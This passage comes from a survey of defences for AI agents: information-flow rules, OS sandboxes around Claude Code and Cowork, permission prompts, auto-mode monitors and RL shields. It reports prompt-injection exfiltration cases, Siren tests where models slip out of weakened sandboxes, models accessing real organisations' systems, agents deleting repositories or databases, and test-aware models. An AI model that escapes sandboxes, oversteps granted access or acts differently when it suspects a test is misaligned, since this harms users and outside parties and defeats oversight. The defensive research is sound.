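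Costa and colleagues prove that their checks can stop secret data from flowing directly into public places, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. To prevent this, the monitor would in effect have to refuse any call that could write to a public place once the agent had used a tool that may read secrets. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives an example of such a leak in CaMeL. If a plan fetches a public web page a secret number of times, anyone who can read the site's access log can learn the number by counting the requests, even though no request contains it.

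### What the rules cost on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, rules enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

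Without rules, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. With rules, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES, after the researchers excluded cases that AgentDojo misjudged or that the rules deliberately allowed. The rules alone therefore provided the security in this test. Hiding data in variables recovered part of the lost usefulness, except on travel tasks, where the rules hardly hinder an ordinary agent and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over an ordinary agent under the same rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

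Palumbo and colleagues found a similar drop in completed tasks when they used FORGE to enforce FIDES's rules on AgentDojo's ordinary agent, with the benchmark's built-in defence also on. When not under attack, the agent completed 33.2% of tasks, compared with 62.5% under their own hand-written rules for particular actions and arguments.

Measurements of CaMeL vary widely. Tallam and Miller give its completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%. In later tests by other groups the rate is lower:

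- Nikolaou and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks.
- *Kairos* (2026) reports averages of 38.0% and 40.4% with two different models. At most 0.4% of attacks succeeded.
- *SecureClaw* (2026) reports 29 of 97 tasks, and none of 629 attacks succeeded.

The models and the adaptations of CaMeL's code differ, so these figures don't show a decline. In all of them, CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks, and its effect on task completion depends heavily on the planning model. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their own extension of it without attacks, and found two causes of failure. In 22 tasks, the plan failed under both systems because it didn't do what the user had asked, which a better model might fix. In 17 others, both systems blocked the plan for breaking a rule, and better planning would help only if the rules permit some way to do the task.

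Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reply that such comparisons are unfair to the protected agents, because an unprotected agent gets credit for tasks that, in real products, it could complete only by asking the user to approve each consequential action. They therefore counted the tasks that agents could finish without any approval. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks, FIDES 50.1%, and their new system Prudentia 59.1%. Prudentia gives the planner the rules and labels, so it can look for a permitted route instead of running into refusals. The argument is convincing for products that ask before every consequential action. Where users have turned those prompts off, the ordinary agent's higher overall completion rate is the relevant comparison, along with its higher risk.

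Another successor, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), adapts the plan-first design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner never receives the screen's contents, so it has to write a plan with branches for what the screen might show. A quarantined model then supplies what the screen actually shows.

Nikolaou and colleagues check CaMeL's plan before any tool runs, so they can reject a plan that opens a security incident and never closes it. A monitor watching the run can't detect that failure in time. In one test, a user in a hurry told the agent to skip the approval and disconnect a computer from the network. The checker rejected the resulting plan because a fixed rule, meant to apply regardless of what the user wants, required human approval for every such disconnection.

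### Tasks that mean following someone else's instructions

Rules against outside influence can block tasks in which the user wants that influence. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. Once FIDES's planner has read the file, its context is untrusted and the monitor refuses the payment. Costa and colleagues count these refusals as intended behaviour. By their classification, the right actions depend on what the agent reads in 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks, but in only 5% of the workspace tasks. The rules are therefore nearly sufficient for workspace tasks but far from sufficient for banking and Slack tasks.

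Christodorescu and colleagues argue that agents are useful partly because they can take in new instructions. For example, an agent asked to summarise a problem report might find that the problem depends on another one, and summarise both. They compare this to programs that load extra code while running, such as web browsers. Browsers can usually identify where a script came from and confine it, but agents generally can do neither. Christodorescu and colleagues think that whether a change to the task is welcome depends on where the instruction came from and how large the change is. A label can record the instruction's origin, but judging the size of the change requires knowing the original task.

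The designers offer two ways out. Restricting the quarantined model's answer to a fixed menu, such as "schedule a meeting" or "forward the email", lets a stranger's text choose among actions the planner already had in mind. That suits a routine inbox but not a to-do list that may contain anything. (Sapien handles that case by letting the model that writes the policy read the list.)

Prudentia lets the user vouch for a text. If an email contains ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls, and the agent then carries out all ten without asking again. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 interventions over all the tasks it completed, compared with about 37 for FIDES, but Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks.

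Endorsement adds the information that the fixed rules lack, which is that the user wants this text followed. It also makes one click more dangerous, because if the user overlooks an eleventh job that an attacker added, the agent may carry it out with the user's full authority. Kolluri and colleagues assume that users review such requests carefully, and they leave the design of the dialog to future work.

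### Labels that spread and labels that are wrong

Labels only become more restrictive as an agent combines data, so a long task can end with results that the agent is allowed to send to almost nobody. Researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using teams of agents that shared a job of up to 20 tool calls. Some calls introduced secret data, and an agent that received it kept the secret label from then on. The researchers measured the share of calls that introduced secret data or ran under a secret label.

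The team's arrangement affected how far labels spread. When 4 of the 20 calls were secret, the share of labelled calls was about 5 percentage points higher if all messages passed through a central agent than if the agents that needed to communicate had direct links. Secrets stayed more contained in larger teams and when a few agents held all the secret tools. But larger teams can need many more links, and someone has to monitor each one. Even with the ideal links, labels still spread to calls that had introduced no secrets. The simulation used no language model and counted labelled calls rather than failed tasks, so it doesn't show how much work would be lost.

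Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need ways to remove labels safely. FIDES postpones the problem by keeping data in variables until the planner has to read it. Costa and colleagues also point to methods that identify which parts of the context influenced a model's answer and label the answer accordingly. If such a method overlooks an influence, the monitor will enforce a label that is too permissive.

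Somebody also has to assign the first labels and write the rules. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. This gives a clear baseline for an experiment, but it isn't possible in an office where nobody knows the attacks beforehand. For example, their labels treated the amount of a bank transaction as trusted. In one run, the planner read a large amount, judged the transaction suspicious and changed the user's password, as the task required. The monitor allowed the change because the planner had read only trusted fields. Yet anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so a stranger could have caused the password change.

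The number of rules depends on the design. FIDES used three generic policies for all of AgentDojo, while CaMeL has a policy function for each tool. Tallam and Miller expect that in a company with hundreds of tools, these functions will become inconsistent and hard to audit. They suggest shared rule modules and three levels of risk, with free access to harmless data, a quick confirmation for changes within the user's own files, and strict checks for payments and outgoing messages. These levels can be the same for every task. The levels reduce refusals by accepting more influence from untrusted data where the designer expects little harm.

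### The right recipient for the wrong purpose

A list of permitted readers treats privacy as a property of the data and the recipient. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that whether a flow of information is proper depends on its setting. For example, medical details may belong in a health app but not in a restaurant booking service. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) divide the theory's norms into five parts: the sender's role, the recipient's role, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes.

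Sending the same details to the same recipient can be proper for one task and improper for another. Suppose a user with diabetes wants the assistant to mention the condition when booking a dinner. The restaurant becomes a permitted reader. A week later, the user asks the assistant to ask the restaurant about a lost umbrella, and the assistant mentions the diabetes again. The data, its origin, its label and the recipient are the same, so a rule that considers only these must allow both messages or neither. No attacker is involved, so a rule about trusted decisions doesn't help either.

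Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their design. Prudentia lets users endorse untrusted data but not declare private data fit to share, because whether sharing is appropriate often depends on the situation. When a check fails, they prefer to ask the user about that particular call. This helps when a recipient isn't on the list, but the message about the umbrella would pass the check, so the user would never be asked. Odersky and colleagues set a narrower goal, and their guarantee doesn't cover an agent's errors of judgement.

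Tran and colleagues propose turning the norms into a check that runs on every message, outside the agent's control. Its inputs are the sender, the recipient, the labels and the task. The check's code could stay the same for every task, but a trusted component would have to supply the task. They also propose that a trusted authority issue separate, revocable capabilities for each task, specifying the destination, the type of data and the purpose of the transfer. With such a capability, the assistant could tell the restaurant about the diabetes for the booking but not for the umbrella. They write that it is an open research question how finely these capabilities should distinguish one purpose from another.

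## Sandboxes around files, networks and credentials

A sandbox places the same limits on files, networks and credentials whether the agent is repairing a website or following an instruction planted in an email. It therefore works without information about the task, which a monitor needs to check the purpose of a transfer. Developers use sandboxes mostly for programming agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which do much of their work by running commands on a computer.

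### What the operating system checks

To open a file or contact another computer, a program has to make a system call to the kernel, the central part of the operating system. A sandbox attaches rules to a program, and the kernel checks the program's system calls against them. The rules also apply to any other program that the first one starts, so an agent can't avoid them by running a script.

The rules usually cover four kinds of access:

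- **Files:** the agent may read some folders, change others and not see the rest.
- **Processes:** the agent can't inspect or interfere with programs outside the sandbox.
- **Network:** the agent can connect only to approved addresses, or to none. A proxy, which is a program that relays outgoing traffic, often makes this check.
- **Credentials:** passwords, keys and access tokens stay outside the sandbox unless a task needs them.

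Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that file and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, an agent could send out any private key it can read. If it can change any file, it could weaken the sandbox and regain network access.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three ways to build a sandbox. Claude Code uses the sandboxing tools of the user's operating system, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. By default, the agent can read files and write inside the project folder, but it can't use the network. Code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service runs on Anthropic's servers in a gVisor container, where a separate program handles most system calls so that they don't reach the real kernel directly. Cowork, an assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, which can access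 only the folders the user has chosen. One drawback of this stronger separation is that a company's security software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators have to export its logs afterwards.

In all three designs, the component that checks access receives a file path or a network address, but never the user's request. Identical system calls get the same result whatever the task, so the permissions are task-independent by the strict definition.

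Tiffany and colleagues point out that system-call filters and path rules are traditionally based on a program's fixed purpose, which a general-purpose agent lacks. This is less of a problem for a programming agent, because most tasks on a project involve the files in one folder. A developer can restrict the agent to that folder without knowing its next task.

### One configuration and three tasks

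Suppose a developer uses an agent to maintain an online shop. The agent can read and change the project folder and read the installed programming tools, but it has no network access or credentials. It can run any program under these limits. The developer gives it three tasks.

The first is to fix a failing test. The agent reads the code, edits it and runs the tests again. Everything it needs is inside the boundary.

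The second task is to update a dependency, an outside library that the shop's code uses. The new version is on a public package registry, so the agent needs an exception for the registry's address. The third is to deploy the new version of the shop to production, the live system that customers use. The agent has to reach the production server, and the server has to accept the agent's credential.

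| Task | Exception | What later tasks could do with it | Narrower exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a test | none | nothing new | none needed |
| Update a dependency | connection to the package registry | download any package, or send data out if the registry accepts uploads | a private copy of the registry that offers only approved packages and refuses uploads |
| Deploy to production | connection to the server, with a credential | change the live shop and its customer data | a deployment service that keeps the credential and accepts only reviewed versions |

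If the developer leaves the broad exceptions in place, both still apply during the fourth task. Suppose that task is to fix another test, which fails with an error about a missing database column. The agent decides that the database is out of date and updates it. Before it had network access, it could only have updated the test database in the project folder, but now it may update the customers' database instead.

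The order of the tasks therefore matters, even though the sandbox's code doesn't use the task. A configuration sufficient for all three tasks has to include some way to deploy, so it can't be tight for fixing a test, by the same argument as for the refund and the inbox summary.

The developer could withdraw each exception when its task ends. That closes the connection, but the new library that came through it remains in the project folder, and its code runs whenever the tests do. In the third task, code that the agent wrote while fixing the test goes to the production server, where the sandbox no longer limits what the code can do, so someone has to review it first.

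Withdrawing exceptions also takes work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but demanding, because each new capability must be configured separately and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. People who tire of this work can grant more access. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

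Their example is a common kind of GitHub token that lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. An agent that summarises the open issues in one repository needs only two tools, both read-only. A token limited to reading that repository would be much safer, but the next task is to repair a faulty build, which requires write access, and the one after that may concern a different repository.

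### Harm outside the boundary

Suppose the failure set consists of any change to a file outside the permitted folders, any connection to an unapproved address, and any use of a credential kept outside the sandbox. If the sandbox has no gaps, the agent can't cause any of these failures, whatever its task, because a check blocks every route to them. The developer doesn't have to predict what the agent will try or find out whether a planted instruction has deceived it.

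An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows the value of rules that don't depend on the request. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like ordinary instructions for a job. One of its steps was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

A policy derived from the request could easily have allowed this, because the request included it. Sapien and *Trident* keep strangers' text away from the model that writes the policy, but here the stranger's text arrived as the user's own words. The defences Anthropic had trained into the model also rely on detecting departures from what the user wants, and here there were none. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the leak, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the outgoing message.

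The guarantee holds only if the sandbox has no gaps, and developers make mistakes when they build sandboxes. Anthropic found that the established components, such as gVisor and the virtual machines, held up well, while a filter it had written itself failed. Outsiders also reported three flaws in Claude Code that had a common cause. The boundary was sound, but settings in a project folder could take effect before it was in place and before the user had agreed to trust the folder.

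### Harm inside it or through an approved service

Inside the boundary, the agent can do anything, including deleting the whole shop or adding a fault that charges customers twice, without making a forbidden system call. Backups and version control, which keeps every earlier version of the code, make most such damage reversible as long as the agent can't alter the stored copies. Cowork also has a setting that lets the agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them. This prevents accidental deletion without any knowledge of the task, but it also rules out tasks such as removing duplicate files.

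Data can also leave through an approved service, which is harder to prevent. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on its list of approved destinations. An outside researcher showed that a file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions that made Claude send other files from that folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox "worked perfectly", in Anthropic's words, but its filter let the files through because their destination was on the list.

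Anthropic had thought of the list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each approved address as permission to use every function that anyone can reach there. To fix the flaw, it added a check that the request belongs to the user's own session. This check is the same for every task and blocks access to other people's accounts, but it doesn't determine whether the user wanted a particular file uploaded to their own account.

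Similarly, a developer who approves the package registry's address in the shop example may intend to allow only downloads, but the exception also allows any other request the registry accepts.

### Shells and interpreters

A tool allowlist works best when each tool does one recognisable thing, as send_money does. A shell runs any command it is given, so an agent allowed to use one can delete files, change settings or send data out unless something else prevents it. Allowing an interpreter for a language such as Python has the same effect, because the agent can write a program to do anything the list leaves out.

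Rules about the wording of commands help only a little, because many different commands can have the same effect and a command that runs a program may contain only the program's file name. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model approves or refuses actions for the user, suspends standing permissions for the whole shell, common interpreters and package managers' run commands. It keeps narrow permissions, such as one for running a code formatter. Anthropic admits that any list of dangerous permissions will be incomplete.

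A sandbox avoids the problem by checking effects. When any program tries to change a file outside the project folder, the kernel receives a system call that names the file, whatever the command looked like. But the kernel has very little information about what the change means. It can detect that a program is overwriting the shop's payment code, but not whether the new version is correct.

Designers of browser agents must also choose the level at which to apply rules. Rules about mouse clicks don't help much, because a click can open a menu or place an order. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites. These messages show what a click does, provided the websites' developers explain what the messages mean. Predicting from a user's request which messages to allow is still a research problem.

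### How often people approve

Claude Code began without a sandbox. It let the agent read files freely and asked for the user's approval before each change, command or network connection. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, the figure Tu and Tu cite, and Anthropic found that the more prompts users saw, the less attention they paid to each one.

Adding the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped, so this figure measures convenience. But it also suggests that most of the access programming tasks need is the same from one task to the next, because a single boundary could cover it. The remaining prompts presumably concern exceptions like those in the shop example, where the right permission depends on the task.

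Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, and also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. This requires them to notice problems in time, which becomes harder as agents write longer commands and work in teams.

The exceptions are also a weak point. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a hasty approval can let a command run unsandboxed. The first version of Cowork had no way to grant exceptions. Anthropic chose this design because people who don't program can't be expected to judge a command, and accepted that some tasks would be impossible.

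Auto mode handles exceptions by having a second model judge them. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, which might persuade it to approve. In 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%.

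In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For instance, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, and the model treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. The model's error was in interpreting the task, which the sandbox does not do. The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 cases. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

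### Damage done with granted access

Some of the clearest cases involve no attacker. In Anthropic's internal log, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository, another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to agents being too eager to help. A tighter boundary could have prevented each one, but only by withholding access that somebody had given the agent for a reason.

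Tiffany and colleagues cite agents elsewhere that emptied users' inboxes and deleted production databases. In another of their cases, a browsing agent couldn't find what it was looking for, so it collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. Assistants are ordinarily allowed to browse the web and send email, and no rule about destinations could distinguish those emails from welcome ones.

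Attackers can use the same kind of access. According to a report that Parkinson and colleagues cite, a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found, and the agent's credential allowed every step.

A more serious case without an attacker occurred in 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as a security exercise. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, as was then its normal practice, and the model ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.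 The institute no longer switches on internet access by default.

The exercise took place on a simulated network, so the model probably didn't need access to most of the internet. A limit on which destinations it could reach would have prevented much of the harm, and the institute could have set that limit once for all such exercises. This remedy isn't available for tasks that need the open internet, such as searching for information on unfamiliar sites.

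In four other incidents, the network restriction that was supposed to contain Claude was missing. An outside company had built security tests for Anthropic, with instructions telling Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration error left the test systems connected to the internet, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million records of model activity found no other case as severe. Such incidents are therefore rare, but the model's instructions could not have made up for the missing network rule, because they were wrong about the network.

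Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents in both groups to poor operational security and to faults in the models, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A sound boundary would have contained the models' faults, and even without one, a more restrained model might have stopped when it noticed that the systems were real.

### Relying on restraint where the boundary has gaps

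Anthropic has measured how far such restraint goes. It placed models in deliberately weakened sandboxes, gave them routine tasks, and left something outside that would help them finish. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

| Model | Scenarios in which it used something from outside |
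|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

With a sound sandbox, all three figures would be zero. With the weakened one, the rate for Mythos 5 was more than twelve times that for Mythos 5.2. The safety of a sandbox with a gap therefore depends on which model is inside, so a developer who keeps one loses the main advantage of a boundary that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

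Even the lower rates are high for a security boundary. If a company ran 10,000 tasks with gaps and temptations like these, a rate of 3.1% would mean that the agent used something it was not supposed to have 310 times. Real sandboxes should have fewer gaps and real tasks should offer less temptation, so the actual number would be smaller, but the test can't show by how much.

Anthropic now runs a set of tests called Siren before releasing a model. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) explains that the scenarios are meant to be tempting. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, describes 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, all inside a second, hardened sandbox that protects real systems. The task may stress urgency or ask the model to search for something, but it never tells or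 permits the model to leave the sandbox.

Siren distinguishes reaching outside the sandbox from using what is there, and separately counts use without any reasonable authorisation. The newer models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, as *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) also reports. They made unauthorised use of what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. So the newer models still go through gaps fairly often, and the improvement is mainly in what they do afterwards. That improvement helps little if reading a file is itself the harm, as it would be with medical records.

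Anthropic hasn't fully established why the newer models do better, though training on respecting boundaries may have contributed. Pogorelec adds that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model holds back partly because it suspects a test, the measured rate will be lower than the rate in real use.

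Models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when their standing instructions described the sandbox and its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked permission. For the newer models, the rate fell to about 2% or lower. Some of the earlier behaviour may therefore have come from models that didn't know where the boundary was. Developers can provide such a description for every task with almost no effort.

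Anthropic then combined the description with a tool for reporting gaps and auto mode's check on each action. Unauthorised use fell to zero in five of the models tested and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. These results come from artificial scenarios and don't estimate the risk in ordinary use. According to 杨, Anthropic also warns that such measures can't replace configuring the sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws.

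## Retraining the agent while its permissions stay fixed

Retraining the agent can't change what an external permission layer allows, because the layer doesn't take the agent's weights as input. A correct layer therefore protects the retrained agent as well as it protected the old one.

The permissions stay fixed only if retraining doesn't change the permission layer. In systems where a language model writes the task policy or judges each action, that model is part of the layer. A company that uses one model for both the agent and the policy writer changes the permissions whenever it updates that model.

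Even with a fixed layer, retraining changes which permitted actions the agent takes, so a new policy can result in harmful actions that the layer wrongly permits as easily as a new task can. In the warehouse with the unmapped pit, a robot that had settled on a harmless route could switch after retraining to an equally short one through the pit. Its failure rate would rise from 0% to 100% with the same task, reward and shield. Training can also steer an agent towards an error, because a harmful shortcut that the shield fails to block earns reward like any other.

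New skills are a separate danger because they can let an agent do more with a permitted action than the designers assumed. Suppose an assistant may query a sales database for the total spending of any group of at least ten customers. The designers want to keep each customer's spending private and think totals are harmless. A more capable model could get the total for eleven customers, then the total for ten of them, and subtract to find the eleventh customer's spending. The rule was wrong from the start, since it always permitted both queries, but testing with the old model would not have exposed the mistake if that model never tried subtracting the totals.

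New skills are less likely to make a drone's shield inadequate, because a motor command has the same physical effect whichever policy chose it. They are more likely to make a permission to run programs or write text unsafe, because it covers an unlimited number of programs and texts, and designers tend to judge it by the ones they have seen.

### Taking the shield away

Removing a shield shows how much of an agent's safety came from the shield and how much the agent learned. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tests this with a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a network of corridors and wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by making the other snake crash. While the agent's snake moves along a corridor, the shield calculates the collision risk of each possible turn at the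 next crossing and blocks any turn whose risk exceeds a set limit. If every turn exceeds the limit, the shield allows the least risky one.

The researchers trained one agent without a shield and three with different shields. Two of these shields also took 100 points off the agent's reward for each blocked turn. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 with none. The table shows the results for agents whose reward encouraged them to cut off their opponent:

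| Shield during training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| 1% risk limit | 698 | 906 |
| 1% risk limit, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| 50% risk limit, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

All four agents did about equally well with the shield on, but the agent that had never had a shield did best with it off. An agent cannot learn that crashes are bad if its shield prevents every crash and it isn't penalized for proposing one. Penalties helped, but the penalized agents still did worse without the shield than the agent that had never had one. Könighofer and colleagues suspect the penalties weren't enough because a blocked turn might have led to a crash only several moves later, which makes it harder for the agent to learn what was wrong with the turn.

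Carr and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since they report that agents remain safe after starting out with a shield. They used six grid worlds in which the agent can't observe everything. After 1,000 episodes of training, they either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. Their counts of safety violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six worlds, show that "safe" was only approximately true:

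| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |

The results conflict mostly because of what happened after the shield was removed. The Snake agents could use only what they had learned behind the shield, whereas Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning without it. When the shield is phased out gradually, an agent occasionally makes a move that the shield would have blocked and learns from the result, while the shield still prevents most accidents.

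The unshielded agents used for comparison also differed between the two studies. A Snake agent soon learns that losing carries a 100-point penalty. In Carr and colleagues' worlds, rewards are so rare that in one of them an agent moving at random reaches the goal about 1% of the time. Unshielded agents often learned little there, so a shielded start had a weaker baseline to beat. The two studies suggest that shielded training is a good starting point for further training, but that a policy trained only behind a shield isn't ready to run without one.

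*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) also examined whether agents come to depend on a filter, testing 880 agents with and without their filters. It found that they sometimes do. With one common algorithm and one type of filter, agents that balanced a pendulum succeeded every time, with or without the filter. Agents that learned to dock a spacecraft in two dimensions succeeded in 92% of attempts with the filter and 34% without it. Training with a small penalty for each intervention narrowed the gap, to 73% with the filter and 46% without it. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty succeeded about as often with the filter (89%) as without it (92%).

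Results also varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed, so a developer can't infer from the training method whether an agent depends on its filter. The task probably matters too. A pendulum's reward is highest when it is upright, far from the forbidden angles. A spacecraft is rewarded for closing the distance, which pushes it towards the speed limit its filter enforces.

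Across all the experiments, the agents that most consistently did well without a filter were those trained without one and with a reward penalty for each violation. This method is unsuitable where violations during training would do real damage.

### Copying the filter into the policy

Some developers want to remove the filter because it is slow or needs information that won't be available. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) studies teams of robots that must not collide. The filter needs every robot's position and proposed action, and for 20 robots it takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available. A learned policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot and uses only what that robot can sense.

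Simply switching the filter off after training led to frequent collisions. In the researchers' hardest test, three simulated robots crossed an area with four obstacles. The robots trained behind the filter with soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm that Oh and colleagues also used. With the filter removed, they all reached their goals but collided in 98.3% of episodes.

Gadipudi and colleagues give two reasons. First, the filter turns many unsafe proposals into the same safe action, a problem called action aliasing, and SAC comes to overestimate the value of those proposals. Second, the filter keeps robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contain almost no examples of how to escape one.

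They address each cause separately. Against aliasing, they use a learning method called implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from the actions the robots actually executed. To fill the gap in the data, they generate artificial situations in which robots are about to hit something, ask the filter what it would do, and train the policy to imitate its answers. This second step is called distillation. Nothing moves while it takes place, so it causes no accidents. They tested each combination without the filter, both in the original setting and with 16 robots and two obstacles, which the policies had never trained for:

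| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| SAC and distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% |
| IQL and distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |

Distillation accounted for most of the improvement. A method that relies on penalties instead still had collisions in 44% of episodes with three robots and reached only 11.4% of the goals. The full method also worked on small real drones, with every drone reaching its goal without contact in 17 of 18 flights.

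A proof in the paper explains why small imitation errors don't add up to a collision. Let h be a robot's distance from an obstacle beyond a safety margin ρ, so that a collision requires h to fall below −ρ. The filter lets h shrink at a rate of at most α · h, so the robot has to slow down as it gets closer. Let ν be the amount by which the unfiltered policy exceeds this rate. Over a time step Δt,

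hₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − αΔt) · hₜ − Δt · νₜ

Suppose ν never exceeds some value m. Substituting −m/α for hₜ in the right-hand side gives −m/α + Δt · m − Δt · m, which equals −m/α, so if hₜ is at least −m/α, hₜ₊₁ is too. If h starts at zero or more, it therefore never falls below −m/α, however long the robot runs. For example, if α is 2 per second and the policy is never more than 0.1 metres per second too fast, the robot uses up at most 5 centimetres of its margin. This argument applies to robots that set their velocity directly, but the robots in the table control their acceleration, and for them Gadipudi and colleagues rely on measurements.

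Distillation makes the safety layer less reusable than an external one. The bound depends on ν, which depends on the policy's weights, so further training can invalidate it. The researchers' tuning results hint at this. When they gave the task reward more influence, the robots reached up to 97.9% of their goals and still had no collisions in the original setting, but collisions increased in the unfamiliar setting with 16 robots. A developer who retrains a distilled policy for a new task therefore has to measure its errors again and may have to repeat the distillation, neither of which is necessary with an external filter.

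### Keeping the same filter in place

If the filter stays on, the agent can adapt to it. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, two four-legged robots race for each other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Robots that trained and played with the same filter won 76.5% of their games. According to the paper, these robots learn tactics that avoid unnecessary interventions by the filter, but the paper doesn't report how often the filter intervened.

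The paper's evidence is indirect and comes from adding the filter to robots trained without it. The filter made these robots safer, in one case raising the share of games without a violation from 69.1% to 91.5%, while their share of wins changed by no more than 7.4 percentage points. In a version with one attacker and one defender, however, the filter reduced the best of these robots' share of wins from 68.1% to 46.0%. The paper's explanation is that such robots keep proposing unsafe actions, and the constant corrections disrupt their play.

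Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, counted interventions before and after retraining. Their filter lets a simulated car take an action only if all the cars could still brake to a stop along their routes without colliding. They fine-tuned each of ten policies that crashed often on two road maps, one of which the policy had never trained on. The filter stayed on throughout, and each intervention reduced the policy's reward.

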